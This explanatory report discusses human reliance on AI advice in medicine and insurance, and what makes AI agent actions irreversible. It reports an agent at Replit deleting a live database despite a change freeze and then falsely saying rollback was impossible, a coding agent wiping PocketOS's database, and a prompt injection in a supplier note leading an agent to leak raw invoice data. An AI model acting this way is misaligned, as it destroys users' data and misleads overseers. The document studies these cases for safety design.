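A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring but changed how clinicians got the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians paste each case into a customized GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis. It could also compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and list where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they consulted the AI first and 82 percent when they wrote down their own answers before consulting it. Those initial answers, made with only conventional resources, scored 75 percent. The AI alone scored highest (the paper gives both 87 and 90 percent),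 but its lead over the assisted clinicians wasn't statistically significant.

Among the clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway, which would make it less likely to correct a clinician's mistake.

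Later trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial of patient management in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and didn't clearly outperform the model alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, assisted physicians and the AI alone performed about equally, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either being considerably better. Physicians can evidently benefit from AI advice when it comes in a usable form, but none of these trials established that a physician and an AI together do better than either alone.

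### Dividing the work in breast screening

Sweden's breast screening program normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Most of the women don't have cancer, so most second readings confirm there is nothing to find. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide which scans needed a second radiologist, instead of giving radiologists another opinion on every scan.

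The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

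Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

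Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it (sensitivity), a statistically significant difference. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer (specificity). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI support, close to the 50 percent reduction that would have come from dropping the second reading of every scan.

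Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, but nobody yet knows how many of the additional women diagnosed will live longer as a result.

The division of labor clearly explains the saved work. It is less likely to explain the better detection, because no scan had more radiologists than before and most had fewer. The additional cancers were more likely found because of the marks, or because radiologists looked harder at scans that the AI had rated as risky. MASAI introduced the triage and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects. The trial supports replacing standard double reading with this arrangement, but it had no group in which the AI read alone, so it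 can't show whether the radiologists and the AI did better together than either would have alone.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, so AI can improve detection without influencing the radiologists' first reading.

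*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's AI alone with the first radiologist on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI caught 54.1 percent of the cancers and the radiologist 43.7 percent, while specificity was 94.3 percent for the AI and 95.2 percent for the radiologist. Per 1,000 women, the AI found about two more cancers and wrongly flagged about nine more healthy women. The radiologist was therefore more accurate overall, but simple accuracy is a poor measure for this decision because it counts every error the same. The AI was better if missing a cancer is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

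A better AI may also improve mainly on the cases that people already get right. The comparison of software versions above found that the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45 percent. The upgrade would be valuable if the AI worked alone, but a radiologist who reads every scan gains less from it. She most needs help with the cancers she would otherwise miss, and the older version flagged those just as well.

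The next step would be to leave some scans to the AI entirely. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study that used past scans to test having the AI read first and send only the high-risk scans to a radiologist. That could cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had detected. The study couldn't measure how many more cancers radiologists might find with more time for difficult scans. England launched a much larger screening trial in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

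## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

A radiologist reading a scan that an AI has marked can accept an incorrect mark or dismiss a correct one. Accepting an incorrect mark is automation bias if the scan shows that the mark is wrong, and dismissing a correct one is unwarranted rejection. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

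Automation bias can also occur when a system gives no advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, a radiologist makes an error of omission when she overlooks a tumor because the AI didn't mark it.

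### What an agreement rate hides

Companies can most easily count how often their staff agree with the AI, but they can't use that number to tell good judgment from bad. Suppose two insurance clerks, Marta and Jonas, each judge 100 claims with an AI that gives correct advice on 80 of them. If each accepts its advice 80 times, their agreement rates are the same, even if Marta accepted only correct advice and Jonas accepted some that was wrong.

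| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Jonas | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Of two clerks who get AI advice on claims, Marta accepts 95 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice, while Jonas accepts 80 percent of each. Jonas would do as well by rejecting the advice on one claim in five at random. If his manager tells him to trust the AI more, he will accept more of its mistakes too. To see the difference between the clerks, the company has to find out which advice was right and calculate each clerk's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

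The rate at which people accept wrong advice can overstate the AI's influence, because people sometimes make the same mistake without its help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion from the assistant 55.8 percent of the time when they could see it, but also 38.8 percent of the time when they couldn't. Only the 17-point difference could come from the advice, and it may be due to chance. An experiment on automation bias therefore needs either a group without advice or a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice.

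Deferring to the AI can be reasonable. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), this depends on how good the recommendation is and what grounds the person has for accepting it. A clerk who has seen a year of audited results from a very accurate AI has good grounds, even if she can't check today's claim herself.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI appeared to suggest a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated its suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

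Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 percent for moderately experienced radiologists and 82 and 46 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped mostly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

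These gaps compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so they include any help the right suggestions gave. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but it does not measure how many cancers they miss as a result in a real clinic.

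Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten British screening readers with a real AI product and tracked their eyes. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, and they looked at slightly fewer points per second. They made the error of omission, searching an image less when the AI had not marked it. But they cleared 39 percent of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 21 percent without AI, so they clearly weren't following every mark. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and every reader did the AI round second, which may also have affected the results.

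Outside radiology, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, had 223 physicians and nurses judge from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. The odds of a correct judgment were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct. For someone who is right half the time, a tenfold increase in the odds would mean being right 91 percent of the time. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy, and it was unclear whether introducing the AI had helped overall.

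People who had done well without AI, and people with more work experience, made better decisions with it. Their stated trust in AI had no significant effect, so surveying staff attitudes is probably a poor way to predict who will accept bad advice. The participants may also have had little reason to doubt the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, describes a wound test of the same design in which the researchers didn't warn participants that the recommendations could be wrong.

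### What makes wrong advice convincing

People who see an answer before examining a case tend to look for evidence that fits it, an effect called anchoring. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example in which an AI wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and a language model's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. A person who reads this explanation before looking closely will probably find some asymmetry, since few moles are perfectly symmetrical.

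Xu and colleagues asked 623 lay people to judge images of moles and 153 primary care physicians to judge images of a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw its answer first. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants in most groups. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who also read a language model's explanation. The measure is crude because each person saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and someone who got them all wrong only because they were hard would also count as deferential.

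A second mechanism is that people learn to stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. If the AI is 99 percent accurate, a clerk who checks every claim finds on average at most one error per hundred claims, and she can't know in advance which claim it will be. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, on a similar effect in cancer screening, where people reading the scans miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become rarer. If the same holds for mistakes in AI advice, experiments in which three suggestions in ten are wrong may understate how likely people are to miss a rare error.

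Checking also takes effort that may not seem worth it. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check. Checking every case pays if

qdL > c

Suppose the AI is wrong about one claim in 100, and a clerk's five-minute check catches half of its errors. Checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error costs more than the value of 5 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 1,000 minutes of work, or nearly 17 hours. A large fraudulent claim easily costs more than that. But the insurer bears the loss while the clerk spends the five minutes, so she may find it sensible to skip a check that the insurer would want.

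*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

Time pressure makes it harder to spare time for each check, since five minutes matter more when six patients are waiting. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that hospitals want AI for bone marrow analysis because they have too few specialists, so the people who are supposed to catch its errors are short of time from the start.

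*Black Box Warning* describes an older result in which software reading heart tracings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of these wrong diagnoses, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians evidently caught most of the errors, but a drug that prevents clotting can cause serious bleeding in someone who never needed it.

Confident, fluent wording also makes advice more persuasive. In the mole test, lay people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence gained 8.6 percentage points in accuracy when the answer was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong. With an explanation from a language model, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. The explanations were persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

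The explanations still helped the lay people on average, as their accuracy rose by 7.7 points with the explanations and 4.8 points without them. The AI was right on ten of their twelve images, so the larger gains from right answers outweighed the larger losses from wrong ones. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. The harm falls on the people who get wrong answers, such as someone who dismisses a melanoma because of a well-written paragraph.

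### Why people reject right advice

In the last section's calculation, a clerk with a very accurate AI did harm mainly by overruling it when it was right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that just approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them. They also underestimate the AI's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics.

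The same article lists a general preference for human judgment over machines, but the evidence for this is less clear. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell about equally in both groups. Any extra distrust of machines didn't protect the physicians, and part of what researchers call automation bias may just be how people treat advice in general.

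People sometimes learn from experience to reject advice. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms, so a nurse who ignored an alert would usually have been right. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how such alerts lead clinicians to ignore the valid ones too. The hospital needs a program with fewer false alarms, because telling nurses to take these alerts more seriously would mostly waste their time. The program also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so nurses couldn't safely assume that a patient without an alert didn't have sepsis.

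### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people anchor on the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a version of this from the dermatology research, in which the user first offers a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

The trials don't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy overall. By the end of Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who had decided first were about as accurate as people who had seen the AI's answer first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who decided first scored slightly lower than those who consulted the AI first. Deciding first may make people anchor less on the AI's answer but more on their own, since a physician who has written down a diagnosis may want to defend it. Goh and colleagues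 suggested this, along with poor prompting, as a possible reason why GPT-4 didn't help the physicians in their study.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for radiologists to read each mammogram unaided and document their impression before the AI's answer appears. From these records, a hospital could see which correct judgments the advice had overturned and use those cases in training. But the radiologist has to finish a full reading before getting any help, so the AI no longer saves reading time.

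Another approach is to make people reconsider. In a study by Xu and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's answer before making their first judgment then judged each image again with the answer hidden. This may have reduced the anchoring, which would explain why seeing the AI's answer first made no difference by the end. But every participant made two judgments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reconsidering from that of the order. Liu and colleagues recommend having trainee doctors compare their own reasoning with the AI's, but acknowledge that their recommendations still need testing.

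### Explanations, confidence figures and training

An explanation should help a person reject wrong advice by showing her where the reasoning fails, but the largest recent trial with radiologists only partly supports this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or no advice. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

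Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses most often when the advice came as a list. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they accepted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the short answer, they accepted wrong diagnoses in 25 to 31 percent of cases. This is surprising because listing alternatives is standard medical practice for avoiding hasty conclusions. Perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

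Figures from Spitzer and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with the full reasoning and 30.6 percent of the time with the short answer. Radiologists did better overall with the reasoning, partly because GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave the short answer. The format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, so the reasoning may also have helped by persuading radiologists to accept more right answers.

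In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers about rare blood diseases often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards didn't reduce the effect.

The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment gained the most from the AI's answer alone and the least from a language model's explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a physician decide when to get a second opinion. The experiment is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that these physicians resisted wrong advice, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their score.

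Most research on AI explanations doesn't measure whether people catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of explanations for clinicians. Explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and on decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. A hospital that buys an AI because clinicians like its explanations therefore still knows very little about what will happen when the AI is wrong.

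Confidence figures are meant to tell people which answers to check. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output. Yet the lay people who lost 14.6 points to wrong advice had seen the AI's confidence alongside its answer. No group saw the answer alone, so the figure may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. In-Mind reports that people struggle to use percentages and suggests labels such as "low" and "high" instead. Percentages and labels are both useful only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and Liu and colleagues warn that language models express high confidence regardless.

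Training did not fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice in one randomized trial described by Sánchez. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it included no untrained physicians.

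### Losing the skill to judge

Automation bias affects decisions people make when they have an AI's advice. Loss of skill, or deskilling, is a separate problem that appears when they have to work without that advice. The two can compound each other, because a radiologist who has become worse at reading scans is also worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared only the colonoscopies that physicians performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

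The 19 physicians, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for other factors did not remove the difference. If the drop reflects lost skill, the physicians missed growths in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

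But nobody randomly assigned the AI, so the patients examined without it afterwards may have differed from those examined before. Seasonal changes could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts, and even a real decline might reflect less careful searching rather than lost ability. A physician used to the AI pointing things out may wait for it to do so, and could recover quickly once she knows it is off.

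Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no study besides the Polish one that directly measured physicians' unassisted performance after they had used AI. The Polish result also does not show how AI affects beginners. Liu and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. Comparing detection rates before and after AI use would miss this, because a trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without AI, which could also cover trainees if the hospital compares them with people who learned without it.

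## What makes an action irreversible

A person who checks an AI's work will miss some of its mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on what anyone can do about them afterwards. The company loses a few minutes if an agent deletes the wrong customer record and an employee soon restores it, but if the agent emails a patient's medical history to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget it.

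An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort before they do harm. To judge this, it helps to ask whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how much expense and effort that would take, how soon they could do it, and whether outsiders have already acted on the change.

The definition has to be fairly narrow because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only forward (Sunstein, 2010, *Irreversibility*). Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that grows back after farmers clear it. The new forest may look just like the old one but have different ecological features.

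Here is how six ordinary actions compare:

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | At what cost? | How soon? | Who may already have acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a backed-up record | Yes, if the backup works | A few minutes' work | Within hours | Usually nobody |
| Sending an email | No, once someone has read it | A correction or an apology | Minutes, for the correction | The recipient |
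| Publishing a password | Control of the account, but not secrecy | Little to change it, more to find out who used it | Minutes after someone notices | Anyone who saw it |
| Paying an invoice | Often, if the payee cooperates | Staff time, perhaps a lawyer | Days to months | The payee, who may have spent the money |
| Dismissing an employee | The job, but perhaps not the trust | Back pay, perhaps a settlement | Weeks to years | The employee, who may have moved away |
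| Giving a drug | Sometimes, with an antidote | Further treatment | Possibly too late | Nobody, but the body reacts by itself |

A password published by mistake takes two minutes to change, whether someone notices the same afternoon or a month later. But after a month, a stranger may have used it to copy the customer database, and changing the password won't undo that. Whether money paid on an invoice by mistake can be recovered depends largely on who received it. A regular supplier will probably credit it against the next order, but a fraudster will have moved the money by evening.

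Dismissing an employee is harder to classify. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable if people can only partly remedy it, and adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedy was enough. An employee who gets her job back with full pay may still feel that the company hasn't put things right, and her manager can't easily tell whether she does. Other losses are irreversible because the lost thing was unique. If an agent deletes a customer's only photographs of his late mother, it makes little sense to ask what replacing them would cost.

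Irreversibility is different from both severity and uncertainty. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo, but the typo hardly matters. A bank that freezes a company's accounts on payday causes serious trouble, but it can lift the freeze that afternoon. A demolition crew knows exactly what will happen to the house and can't undo it afterward, while a shop that tries a new website layout for a day doesn't know how customers will react but can switch back. Caution is most useful when an action is uncertain, hard to undo and harmful if it goes wrong.

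### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out why someone facing an irreversible choice should often wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions about developing natural areas. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If a city leaves a forest standing this year, it can still decide next year whether to build, an option it loses by building now.

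In the OECD's example, an owner who leaves a forest standing for now will learn whether keeping it for good is worth 320 or 60 in total. Clearing it at that point is worth 140, so she will clear it only if keeping it is worth 60. An owner who clears the forest now loses the chance to keep it if it turns out to be worth 320, and on average does worse than one who waits. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

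The same reasoning applies to an agent's proposed action. Suppose it gains the company 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 150 with probability 0.3, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

If someone can learn the truth first at a cost of 10, she goes ahead only when the outcome will be good, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60

Now suppose that the company could undo a bad outcome, for a total loss of 20 including the repair. Acting now would be worth

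0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64

Checking first would still be worth 60, which is now less than acting without checking, so the company should skip the check. The odds, the possible gain and the price of the check are the same as before, so the answer changed only because of reversibility. Acting without checking is the better choice when the total loss from a bad outcome is below about 33.

If learning the truth were free, waiting would be worth 70, which is 45 more than acting now. This difference is the quasi-option value, often just called option value, and it is the most that the company should pay to find out. In symbols, with X for the result of acting, it is

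E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

The first term is the average result if the company chooses after learning X, and the second is the result of the better choice if it has to decide beforehand. The difference is never negative, because after learning X the company can still make the choice it would have made without it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something from it. An agent that pauses for approval from a person who clicks "yes" without reading therefore delays the company for no benefit. A careless reviewer isn't much better. Under the previous section's rule that checking is worthwhile when qdL > c, a reviewer who catches one bad action in five provides a benefit of 0.3 × 0.2 × 150 = 9, which is less than the review's cost of 10.

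*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution in more kinds of problems than economists had recognized, but not in all. Option value can also be a minor consideration in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A company may likewise gain more from finding out whether a bad outcome would cost 150 than from refining its theory of waiting.

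### When waiting is irreversible too

The calculation assumed that the good outcome would still be available after the check, but in an emergency it may not be. If the delay shrinks the gain from 100 to 40, checking first is worth 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18, so acting now, which is worth 25, is better. The OECD makes this point about climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime, which is hard to reverse.

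Suppose an agent that monitors a company's network notices at three in the morning that an intruder is copying customer records. If it waits for an employee to wake up and approve a response, the intruder will copy more records, which can't be undone. If it disconnects the database immediately, the website stops working until someone reconnects it. Because disconnecting the database is the reversible choice, there is a strong case for letting the agent do it without approval.

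Option value is a much weaker reason to wait when both options are irreversible. A drug that dissolves clots can save a stroke patient's brain or cause a fatal bleed, but brain tissue dies while the physician does another test. To decide whether to wait, she has to estimate how much she would learn from the test and how much harm the delay would do.

### Why labels on single commands fail

A developer can't reliably label each command as reversible or irreversible in advance, partly because steps that are harmless individually can do lasting damage together. Suppose an agent deletes old backups to free up disk space, which does no harm as long as the original records exist. An hour later it deletes 1,200 records it has identified as duplicates, which could be undone if the backups still existed. A reviewer who judged each step by its label would approve both. If the agent had mistaken two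 customers named Peter Novak for the same person, the younger one's order history would be permanently lost.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an example of an irreversible disclosure. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself.

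The same command can also destroy much more in one system than in another. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one request erased both, with no confirmation step. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored the data from them.

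Even then, the loss wasn't final. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. In the meantime, PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand. Any estimate of how many agent actions are irreversible therefore depends on how much the estimator knows about the systems around the agent.

### The Replit deletion

In a better-known case from July 2025, the main question was whether anyone could restore the earlier state. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

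Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. The agent answered that it had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, was impossible. That was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post reporting that the rollback had worked.

The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin could easily have treated it as permanent. According to SaaStr's account, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for its answer. Lemkin could have checked the answer, since The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

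Before the deletion, SaaStr's staff had also made a mistake by assuming that the test and live versions of the app had separate databases, when both used the same one. Deleting test data usually does little harm, because someone can generate more of it, so this assumption made the agent's access look much safer than it was. Replit later announced that it would automatically separate test and live databases.

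Whether an action can be undone can also change over time. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it, and restoring a live database takes a different procedure. Someone who remembers only that the rollback worked for Lemkin could wrongly expect one to restore their live database.

### Measuring side effects

AI researchers have tried to avoid labels by having agents calculate which options an action would eliminate. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward. The researchers subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward, so they don't have to list every object a robot shouldn't break.

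It is too crude to ask only whether the agent can get back to where it was, because the answer is no whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how much the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at its last step. In one test on a small grid, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent learned to take a longer route and push it to the side. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for making states harder to reach, which lets an agent break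 eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline affects the agent's behavior. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at lost abilities instead of lost states, an approach they call attainable utility preservation. The agent receives

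task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well it could pursue some other goal i afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals can be random. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many goals, probably including the one its designers should have given it. Five random goals were enough in a small grid, although the agent that learned without a model of its world failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone.

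Both measures are much harder to use in larger worlds. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is impractical beyond small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of cells grow and die, and concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them there. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. Compared with an agent trained without the penalty, their agent did between 28 and about 75 percent as much damage to the patterns it should have left alone.

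An agent with access to a company's email would need far more than this, because it would have to predict how people will react to a message and what the company could no longer do as a result. It would also need a sensible baseline to compare its actions against, and doing nothing isn't always one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison.

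### Sorting actions into tiers

Companies can instead have people sort actions in advance. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software for building agents, recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also takes medium-risk actions without approval, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval. Software outside the agent applies the tiers before any action runs.

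In the customer-records job, the AI would read the database and draft the list of duplicates on its own. But if another company runs the model, this sends the customers' data outside the retailer, and nobody can be sure of getting it back.

The 1,200 deletions could go in the notify tier if someone has tested the backup, the backup is on separate storage, and the operator gets the list of deletions while she can still restore the data. But AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists data deletion among the higher-risk operations that need strict approval, along with payments and messages to outsiders. Requiring approval is safer for a retailer that has never tried to restore its backup. The emails belong in the approve tier under either page's guidance.

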